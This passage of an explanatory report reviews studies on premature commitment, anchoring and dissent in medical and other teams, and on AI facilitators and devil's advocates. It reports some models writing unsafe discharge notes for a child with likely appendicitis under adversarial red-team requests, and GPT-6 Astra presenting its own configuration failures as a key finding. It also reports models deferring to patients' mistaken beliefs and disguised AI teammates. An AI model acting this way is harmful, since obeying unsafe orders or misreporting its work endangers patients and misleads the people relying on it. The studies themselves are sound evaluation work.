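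A chatbot can also help members privately before the meeting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people in 391 groups discussed an issue, some of them after a private conversation with a chatbot that helped them think through their views without steering them. The discussions of people who had used the chatbot scored moderately higher on a standard measure of quality (0.31 standard deviations) than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, especially in groups that disagreed. The measure covers how people argue, so it doesn't show whether they would pool more facts. In a similar conversation, a chatbot could ask each member to list what they know that the others may not, which would be worth testing in a hidden profile.

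### Steering without meaning to

A facilitator that only guides how a group discusses can still change what it decides. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 225 groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. Each group did this three times in random order: without a facilitator, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitator that summarized, and with one that looked for common problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

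Neither facilitator made groups agree significantly more, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But both changed how groups divided the budget. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 3.8 percentage points less of it with the summarizing facilitator and 5.5 points less with the other. These differences are too large to dismiss easily (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis and, with nine charities, some difference was likely to appear by chance. Judging by the transcripts, the facilitators often repeated the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, which made those proposals more prominent.

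Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, even though it didn't even out how many messages each person sent. A team therefore can't judge a facilitator by whether members feel heard.

There is no correct way to divide a charity budget, so we can't tell whether these shifts were improvements. In a hidden profile, repeating a fact that only one person mentioned could be what the group needs. Repeating an unusual proposal is riskier because it adds no evidence. The facilitators in Parisi and colleagues' study mostly had proposals to repeat when they summarized a discussion. A facilitator for a medical team could instead list the findings under each diagnosis, name who reported them, and leave out which diagnosis each person prefers.

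## What it means to commit too early, and how language models do it

A team that has listed its findings under each diagnosis still has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Stopping is premature if the benefit of further evidence would still outweigh the drawbacks of getting it, including any risk to the patient from waiting. Further evidence is worth having only if it might change what the team does.

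### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a patient has either disease A, with probability 0.7, or the more dangerous disease B, with probability 0.3. Treating B as if it were A does 100 units of harm, while treating A as if it were B does 10. The right treatment does no harm. A test that is always correct does 5 units of harm.

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Treat for A now | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
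| Treat for B now | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Test, then treat | 5 |

The team should test first. Treating for A immediately would be a serious mistake even though A is the more likely disease, and it would still be a mistake if the patient turned out to have A. Now suppose the patient is getting worse, so that waiting for the result raises the loss from testing to 8. The team should then treat for B immediately. Treating for A would still be wrong, even though A is more likely.

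Without the test, the team can do no better than an average harm of 7, so a perfect test is worth up to 7. If the test is correct only 90% of the time for either disease, its errors leave an average harm of 3.7, so it is worth only 3.3. A team that skips it when its price is 5 has not committed too early.

More information can be worth gathering even when a physician is fairly sure. With these harms, a perfect test that itself carries a harm of 5 is worth ordering whenever the probability of A is between 50% and 95%, so a physician who is 90% sure of A should still order it.

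Real teams rarely have such numbers, and the probability they start from may be wrong. If one member has kept quiet about a finding, the others might put the probability of A at 97%. Treating for A then seems to carry an expected loss of only 3, so skipping the test looks sensible to them. With the missing finding included, the probability might fall to 70%, and the test would be worth doing. A team can therefore weigh its options correctly and still commit too early because its members didn't share what they knew. It makes sense to judge a commitment by what the members collectively know or could easily find out, not by how confident they feel.

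### Anchoring, confirmation bias and groupthink

Several other errors often accompany premature commitment, and each can also occur without it.

Anchoring is the influence of an early answer or number on later judgments. A Columbia University collection of clinical cases describes it as locking onto striking features of a patient's first presentation and failing to adjust when later information arrives. Suppose a physician who first suspected A orders the 90% accurate test, and the result points to B. The probability of B should rise from 30% to about 79%, but the physician raises it only to 45%. The physician's mistake is giving the new evidence too little weight, not stopping too early.

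Confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for and how they interpret it. Monteiro, in *How do doctors / nurses / paramedics / physician assistants etc. think?*, gives the example of a clinician who seeks only evidence that supports a single diagnosis. If diseases A and B both cause fever, tiredness and cough, such a clinician might ask about these symptoms and count every "yes" in favor of A. The clinician would become more confident in A, even though the answers don't help distinguish it from B.

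Groupthink requires a group whose members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. For example, after the senior physician on a team of three announces diagnosis A, the other two clinicians might privately suspect B but say nothing, because each assumes the other agrees with the senior physician. This can happen even when all three already know the test result.

Knowing which error occurred helps in choosing a remedy. Another half hour might help a team that stopped too soon, but a clinician with confirmation bias could spend it collecting more support for the wrong disease. Some early commitments involve no bias, since a clinician who has never heard of B has no reason to test for it. Researchers can induce these biases in experiments, but it is not well established how many real diagnostic errors the biases cause.

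### Physicians who reasoned aloud

In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory* (2009), Tschan, Semmer and colleagues gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which some symptoms suggested a wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis without help, eight found it with help, and six missed it.

The results did not support the researchers' expectation that groups that considered more information would do better. Groups were more likely to be right if they reasoned explicitly, saying how the findings bore on a diagnosis, and if members talked to the whole room instead of to one colleague. This agrees with the evidence from hidden profiles that sharing facts is not enough. A physician who says "the pressure is low, so it must be the lung" gives colleagues a specific step to dispute, which they would not have if the physician stated only the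 diagnosis.

The recordings also showed confirmation bias. The tempting but wrong diagnosis implied that the patient's two lungs should sound different. The simulator produced identical sounds on both sides, but some physicians heard a difference anyway, so an easy check that should have exposed the error did not.

Physicians also often read a crucial fact in the patient's chart but didn't mention it. Others on the team who saw them reading could conclude that the chart contained nothing important. Tschan and colleagues call this illusory transactive memory, because the group relies on a member to report what matters and takes that member's silence to mean there is nothing important to report. A team could make the same mistake with an AI system that has access to the records, by assuming that the system would have flagged any problem.

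The study can't show that explicit reasoning caused the better diagnoses, because it had only 20 groups and assigned none of them to reason aloud. Physicians who already suspect the right disease may have more to explain. According to *AI-assisted human clinical reasoning in the ICU*, checklists and strategies that make clinicians reflect on their reasoning bring clinically important gains in accuracy, although their overall impact is limited.

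### Questions with no right answer

Language models can also answer when they should hold back. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on questions from a US medical licensing exam and from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and mixed these with intact ones. They told the models to pick the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models still picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the exam.

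The researchers also used 861 written health conversations, some of which left out information that a safe answer would need, and 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to draw out unsafe advice. They ran every test twice, the second time with an added safety instruction. For the exams, the instruction was to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the conversations, it was to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if the model lacked information.

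The table shows how often each model gave an answer when it should have held back, before and after the safety instruction.

| Model | US exam, correct option deleted | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
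| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Choosing an option on an exam is probably not a commitment in the sense used here. The model can't order a test or question the patient, so it had already seen all the available evidence when it accepted a wrong answer. A person who had only taken exams in which one option is right would also tend to pick the least bad one.

Whether guessing is a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the instructions did not quantify. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn zero, a blind guess among four options gains a quarter of a point on average, so guessing is the best policy. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses half a point on average, and answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) summarizes a 2025 argument by Kalai and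 colleagues that training and evaluation reward models for guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model trained without a penalty for wrong answers could keep guessing in settings where they do harm.

The exam format doesn't fully explain the results, because the models could abstain from the start and usually didn't. But the rates count a hesitant guess the same as a confident choice. Handler and colleagues had the models state their confidence from 0 to 1, and a model that chooses an option at 0.3 has hardly settled on a conclusion. A clinician who sees only the chosen option can't tell whether it was a guess or a confident choice.

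### Questions that leave something out

The health conversations come closer to premature commitment, because a model that lacks a fact can ask for it with one message. In 181 of them, physicians judged that the model needed more context but saw no sign of danger. With ordinary instructions, the models answered these without seeking clarification 81% of the time on average. When the missing context could have concealed an emergency, they failed only 19% of the time.

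Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing information when a case seems harmless. That may be true, but the urgent and low-risk questions had different passing criteria. A model passed an urgent question if it sent the patient to get care, even if it asked nothing, but it passed a low-risk question only if it sought clarification. The gap in pass rates could partly arise because models recommend a hospital more readily than they ask a question.

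The instructions also favored direct answers by calling for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". Some of those answers probably did little harm. When one patient described recurring hand tremors with no clear cause, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave some interim advice before recommending follow-up care. With the safety instruction, it mentioned causes briefly, prioritized an examination and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75, but the improvement came from referring the patient onward, and the instruction did not direct it to ask questions.

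The adversarial requests mostly test whether a model will obey an unsafe order, rather than whether it commits too early. One described a five-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both sets of instructions, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A model that names appendicitis and still writes the notes has reached the right conclusion and then obeyed an unsafe order, so more evidence about the child would not have helped.

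The models ranked differently on the three tests, which suggests that the tests don't measure a single tendency to commit early. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam and best on the adversarial requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam and second worst on the health conversations. A hospital that wants an AI to ask about missing facts should therefore test it on incomplete cases rather than rely on its exam record. The results for conversations are somewhat less certain than the exam results because GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, did the main grading. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same replies, and the two agreed fairly well.

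### What a cautious instruction changes

On the exam questions, safety instructions reduced the average rate of unwarranted answers from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most but also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on average, so they did more than just answer less often overall. In the health conversations, the gains were between 4 and 8 points, and the models did not start withholding answers to questions that contained enough information.

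*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of whether three models answer "no" only when missing information justifies it. If a complete list of a patient's allergies omits penicillin, the patient has no known penicillin allergy. If the list may be incomplete, the answer is unknown. With simple instructions, all three models wrongly answered "no" on inadequate evidence more often than they wrongly answered "unknown" on complete evidence. Telling them to abstain when unsure reduced the unjustified "no" answers but increased the unnecessary "unknown" answers.

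The difference matters because an instruction can make a model more reluctant to answer without making it better at recognizing when it knows enough. In their exam instruction, Handler and colleagues told models that withholding judgment is "always safer" than guessing. That is false for the patient with disease A or B once delay has raised the cost of the test to 8, because treating for B, a calculated guess, is then the safest choice.

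Asking a good question is usually more useful than declining to answer. BODHI, a framework designed by researchers at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encourages models to seek context and express doubt. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that BODHI raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Like the models Hua and colleagues tested, these could evidently ask but did not by default. The researchers have tried BODHI only on written cases. A busy clinician may tire of an assistant that asks about everything, so a real trial would need to measure whether the answers change the treatment.

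### Whether models consider too few diseases

Before settling on a diagnosis, clinicians make a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the symptoms. A model that commits early might leave out diseases that belong on the list. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, and at each stage they answered questions about possible diseases, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment.

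According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. But they often failed more than 80% of the questions on the differential diagnosis, the initial list of possible conditions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. In 2023, the same group's *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* also found that ChatGPT did best on final diagnoses and worst on initial lists.

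The scoring doesn't establish that conclusion, because a model failed a question if it missed any correct disease or included any incorrect one. Suppose a question offers ten diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. A final diagnosis usually involves one choice, so there are fewer chances to make an error. On the study's accuracy measure, which evidently gives some credit for partly correct answers, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points.

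More seriously, the failure rate doesn't separate lists that were too short from lists that were too long. A model that listed every conceivable disease would fail just like one that listed a single disease, but only the short list would indicate premature commitment. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and they tested no clinicians, so the results can't show that physicians keep a better list.

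Other studies have found that models are good at listing alternatives:

- In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers examined 1,469 outputs of a system used in African primary care. They judged that 83% considered alternatives well or rightly endorsed the clinician's own list, and that 1.6% had major gaps or misleading information.
- In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which concerned patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek scored almost perfectly on differential diagnosis (4.98 on average), but physicians were better at the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to put the correct disease on the list of alternatives instead of naming it as the main diagnosis.
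- *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital physicians, recommends LLMs for expanding a list when the physician is stuck, provided the physician has thought about the case first.

In the poisoning study, models listed possibilities well and had more trouble choosing among them, nearly the opposite of what Rao and colleagues describe. Much of the conflict probably comes from scoring, since reviewers who read a written list can reward a sensible selection, while an answer key requires an exact match. Together, the studies suggest that current models can produce alternatives when asked. That is useful to a team, but it doesn't ensure that a model will hold off on advice when a patient mentions one symptom and asks what to do.

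### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

A patient may also arrive with a favorite explanation. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 exam questions into consultations between a model and a patient simulated by GPT-4o mini. In the neutral version, the patient described the case evenly. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest without leaving it out. After three rounds of conversation, the model had to choose one of the exam question's four options, which were not always diagnoses.

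In another test, the first model talked to the patient, and a second model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the choice. OpenAI built o1-mini to reason at length before answering.

| Model talking to the patient | It decides, neutral patient | It decides, biased patient | o1-mini decides, neutral patient | o1-mini decides, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
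| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

The patient's belief lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points, with the smallest effect on the stronger models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which would attract extra errors even without the patient's belief. The drop in accuracy is better evidence because it comes from comparing the same cases with and without the belief.

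Because the contradicting facts remained in the patient's account, this failure resembles anchoring more than a decision to stop looking. But the results for o1-mini suggest that the patient's belief also made the conversation worse. O1-mini's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%, when it talked to the biased patient itself, and by between 5.5 and 14.8 points when it judged from another model's conversation. That model may have asked fewer questions about other diseases or endorsed the patient's theory, and o1-mini had only the resulting record to work with. A clinician who reviews a patient's chatbot conversation is in a similar position and may need to question the patient again.

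Handing the decision to o1-mini helped the weaker models a great deal, though most of that improvement may come from using a better model. It helped GPT-4o much less, and GPT-4o's accuracy with biased patients fell by one point. The comparison also favored o1-mini because every model had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and only o1-mini could reason privately first.

Instructions helped only modestly. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy with biased patients, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias had mixed effects, from a 2.5-point loss to a 7.8-point gain. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random, did not reliably protect any of the models and reduced Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by 13.3 points.

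Every simulated patient firmly held a wrong belief and used medical terms. Real patients are sometimes right, and their suspicions can be evidence, especially if they have had the disease before. A model that ignored every suspicion would have scored well here but might do worse in a clinic. The experiment therefore gives a better idea of how easily a patient can mislead a model than of how often it happens.

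### Whether the newest models still do it

The six models in the biased-patient experiment date from 2024, and most of the other models above are from 2025 or early 2026. Newer models generally did better in the tests by Rao and colleagues, but in the tests by Handler and colleagues, how models ranked depended more on the kind of task than on how new they were. None of these medical studies included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the strongest publicly available models.

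The best evidence on those two comes from office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

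*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of this from an earlier round, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra had limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

This is premature commitment in the full sense, because nobody forced GPT-6 Astra to pick an option and it could have looked further. Reading a few of the failed runs would have taken very little effort and could have reversed the conclusion. One incident can't show how common such errors are, and Epoch's tasks did not include human teammates who might have caught the mistake.

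Newer models seem better at asking for information they lack, judging by the simulated teams that Wu and colleagues studied. It may be harder for them to doubt an answer that looks complete, because nothing in it shows that information is missing. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A team should therefore not leave an AI to judge for itself whether it has stopped too early.

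## Whether disagreement, real or assigned, prevents early agreement

One proposed remedy for premature commitment is to have somebody disagree. Some groups assign a member to play devil's advocate, and a language model can now take that role. The argument for using one has three premises:

- A group that agrees early stops looking for evidence.
- An objection makes the group look again.
- An AI can object without the embarrassment or risk that keeps people quiet.

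### Groups that disagreed before they met

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of real disagreement. Their pilot-selection task had the same balance of good and bad attributes as the one Zercher and colleagues later used with the chatbot Alex. Each student read a misleading subset of the facts and named a favorite candidate. The researchers then formed groups of three whose favorites matched or differed, and each group had to decide unanimously.

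| Members' first preferences | Groups choosing the right candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Another 19 groups had all the facts from the start, and all chose correctly. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed.

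The results support the first premise quite well. Groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, compared with 26 minutes and 71% for groups that disagreed. Four of the groups that agreed said nothing about the right candidate. One of these groups mentioned no facts about any candidate, because its members stated their preferences and finished.

Disagreement could help even when everyone is wrong, because a longer argument brings out facts about every candidate, including the one nobody proposed. The data fit this explanation. Groups with different wrong favorites mentioned 58% of the facts about the right candidate, compared with 46% for groups that agreed. Once the researchers accounted for how much a group discussed the right candidate, initial disagreement no longer predicted success.

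However, the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a random choice among the four candidates would be right 25% of the time. A group stuck between two wrong candidates might also settle on the right one as a compromise, without realizing it was the best. The benefit of having a member who favors the right candidate is more certain (p = 0.001). But the researchers could not assign people to hold that view, and those who reached it from misleading facts may have been better than average at weighing evidence.

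Stasser and Titus probably found no benefit from disagreement in their student election experiment because they created too little of it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a later count in which members' preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 groups.

This experiment gives the second premise less support. Its groups disagreed from the start, so they had no agreement to reopen. An objection raised after everyone has settled on an answer may be easier to dismiss.

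### Why an assigned objection may carry less weight

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and assigned disagreement in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. A member who really preferred a different option reduced confirmation bias in the group's search for information more than a devil's advocate did. The researchers identified the group's confidence as an important part of the explanation.

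A sincere objection is a good reason to be less confident. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and each physician independently picks the right one 70% of the time. If two physicians say A, the probability of A is 84%. If a third sincerely says B, the probability falls to 70%. But if the third physician was assigned to argue for B, the probability stays at 84%, because that physician would have said B whichever disease the patient had. The group then has to judge the objection entirely by the reasons given for it.

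A sincere dissenter is also more likely to have such reasons, since something led them to a different answer, perhaps a fact the others lack. A devil's advocate may have nothing new to offer and may argue less convincingly for a position they don't believe. When a decision must be unanimous, a sincere dissenter can hold out until the others respond, whereas a devil's advocate has no reason to continue once the exercise is over.

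An assigned role may still help a group use disagreement it already has. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice.

An AI instructed to object is in the same position as the assigned physician, so its disagreement alone isn't evidence that the group is wrong. A team that wants more informative disagreement could ask several AI systems for their opinions without assigning them sides. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants relied more on the majority view of a panel of AIs when more of the panel agreed. But that agreement can mislead if the systems are copies of one model working from the same incomplete record, because they are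 likely to make the same mistake.

### A language model as devil's advocate

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested assigned disagreement by having GPT-3.5 play devil's advocate. In 120 online groups of two or three, people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, members made their own predictions, saw a recommendation from a separate AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

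RiskComp was not very reliable. The researchers had deliberately trained it without data on Black defendants with few prior offenses, and in the experiment it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, arguing against either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's first prediction. The devil's advocate was also either static or interactive. The static version posted three short criticisms at the start. The interactive version read each message as it came in. When it judged that the writer was analyzing the case and agreed with the side it was supposed to oppose, it challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

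Only the interactive version that argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). That is probably no more than about 7 percentage points, or half a decision out of every eight. The researchers compared four versions with the control groups on three main outcomes, so one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. The gain also came mostly from the kinds of cases RiskComp had been trained on, rather than from the defendants it judged least accurately.

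None of the versions significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. When it was right, groups that saw the static criticisms of its advice followed it slightly more often than groups with no devil's advocate, though this could be chance (p = 0.062). Perhaps some people already doubted the advice and found the criticisms weak.

Having GPT-3.5 argue against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model may not have been persuasive enough, or that challenging the majority made people less confident and less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to reject a machine's advice than to admit in front of others that their own first answer was wrong. Newer models argue much better than GPT-3.5, so this finding may be out of date.

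The version that improved accuracy made people feel worse about their teams. On a five-point scale, its users rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. They also had the highest accuracy of any condition but rated their own performance lowest.

### Objecting on behalf of a junior colleague

The third premise, that an AI can object without social consequences, matters most when some members have power over others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were told to prefer safe choices and the junior to prefer bold ones. The junior also believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay.

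Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted after every eight messages. In half of the groups, GPT-4o wrote its own counterarguments, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections privately. It reworded these and posted them among its own counterarguments, so that nobody else could tell where they came from. Only the junior knew about this feature.

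The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can disagree or take a risk without being punished.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relaying the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

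Juniors liked having an AI that raised its own objections, but having the AI relay theirs backfired. When they could message the AI privately, they wrote more, about 709 characters in total compared with 578 without AI, but felt less safe and less influential. The interviews suggest this was partly because some juniors had expected their opinions to count for more if the AI expressed them, but then saw the seniors ignore them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to read the case, follow the discussion and decide what to tell the AI, all at the same time.

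An AI doesn't have a colleague's standing in the group. This may make it easy for the AI to object, since it has no standing to lose, but it may also make its objections easy for people to ignore.

Relaying an objection anonymously can also remove evidence. In the chest injury case, a team that hears "I cannot get a clear sound on the right lung" knows that somebody has listened to the lung. If an AI instead posts "Could there be a problem with the right lung?", the objection sounds like speculation, and nobody knows whom to ask about it. A private channel might be useful for vague doubts, but the AI should say who made an observation unless naming that person would put them at risk.

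These averages are rough, since each AI condition had only 12 juniors. The tasks also had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether either system improved decisions. Final choices matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

### Contrarian teammates nobody knew were AI

If people ignore an AI's objections because they come from an AI, hiding its identity might make them listen. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-person chats without telling them that some teammates might be language models. Supportive AI teammates encouraged people and looked for consensus, while contrarian ones questioned assumptions and challenged agreement. Groups talked for ten minutes about an ethical dilemma, a movie plot or how to rank items for survival in the cold.

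Participants could barely tell their disguised AI teammates from their human ones. They identified 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 27.6% of the human teammates for AI.

In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. It also lowered discussion quality by 0.86, as rated by people who did not know which groups included an AI. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no clear effect on safety. The raters scored whole transcripts, so some of the change in quality may come from the AI's own messages and not from how people responded to them.

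The results for accuracy were different. In the survival task, people ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, and their rankings could be compared with an expert answer. People with one human and one contrarian AI teammate improved more than people in all-human groups, by about 0.85 standard deviations. But people with two supportive AI teammates also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about survival that the model supplied, rather than from its disagreement. The other two tasks showed no clear effect on performance.

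An AI has nothing to fear from objecting, but its objections can still make the people around it less willing to speak, which could keep unshared facts from coming out. A team would also have good reason to object to being deceived about who its members are.

How often and how politely an AI objects may matter as much as whether people know what it is. Judging by their settings, the contrarian teammates posted about a dozen messages in ten minutes. Lee and colleagues' system waited for eight messages between its contributions, acknowledged the other side and asked questions. Juniors were more satisfied with it than with having no AI. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which of these features made the difference.

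### When the majority is right

A devil's advocate argues against the majority whether or not the majority is correct, so a persuasive one can talk a group out of a good decision.

The size of this risk depends on how often the group would have been right anyway. Let q be the probability that it is right before the objection. Let r be the chance that an objection corrects a wrong group, and h the chance that it misleads a right one. The objection then changes the probability of a right decision by

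(1 − q)r − qh.

The change is positive only if r/h is greater than q/(1 − q). If a group is right 80% of the time, the objection has to correct wrong groups more than four times as often as it misleads right ones. Groups that began the pilot-selection task in agreement were right only 7% of the time. For groups like these, an objection would help even if it misled right groups ten times as often as it corrected wrong ones. Experiments with hidden profiles therefore make objections look more useful than they would be in ordinary cases, where the majority is usually right.

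The studies above provide little evidence on how large the harm is. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had no groups in which partly informed members started with a correct majority. Chiang and colleagues found that arguing against the majority had no significant overall effect, but they don't separate their main results by whether the majority was right, so the objections may have done nothing, or the help and harm may have canceled out. The same problem applies to the devil's advocate messages Córdova and colleagues tested, which were combined with summaries and nudges.

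There is slightly more evidence about arguing against an AI's advice. Chiang and colleagues report no significant drop in how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people checking a language model's answers. When the model's guess was wrong, participants who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than those who saw none. That comparison was exploratory and involved individuals, so it may not apply to a group defending a shared opinion.

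A team can reduce the risk by having the AI ask for evidence instead of arguing for another answer. If a team has settled on tamponade, the AI could ask what each person heard when listening to the lungs. Answering takes a few seconds and may reveal the silent lung if the team is wrong. But a persuasive case for a collapsed lung could lead a team that was right about tamponade to put a needle into a healthy chest. None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly, but a question seems the better default when an AI has no facts of its own.

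## Anchoring and the question of who gives an opinion first

When an AI does recommend an answer, the team has to choose whether people see it before or after they form their own opinions. A common rule is that people commit to an answer before they consult the AI. This should protect them from anchoring on the AI's answer, since an early answer tends to pull later judgments toward it. But people can also anchor on their own first answer, and so can a language model that reads it.

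### How researchers measure the pull of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice. It divides how far a person moved by how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, an AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice did not change the person's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice.

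A large weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because advice is also evidence. If neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ is the typical size of the person's errors and s₂ that of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are half as large as the pathologist's, it is 0.8, and the pathologist in the example moved slightly too little. If they are twice as large, it is 0.2, and the pathologist moved much too far. In practice, people give advice a weight of only about 0.3 on average, according to research cited by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

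The measure can't be used when the AI answers first, because there is no initial estimate to put into the formula. Suppose the pathologist sees the AI's 60% before looking at the sample and then answers 58%. Without the AI, the pathologist might have answered 40%, for a weight of 0.9, or 57%, for a weight of 0.33. The formula also gives no result when the advice matches the initial estimate, although agreement may well make the pathologist more confident. And it works only for numbers, so researchers studying diagnosis usually count how often people switch answers.

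### Pathologists working against a countdown

To get a first estimate made without the AI, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

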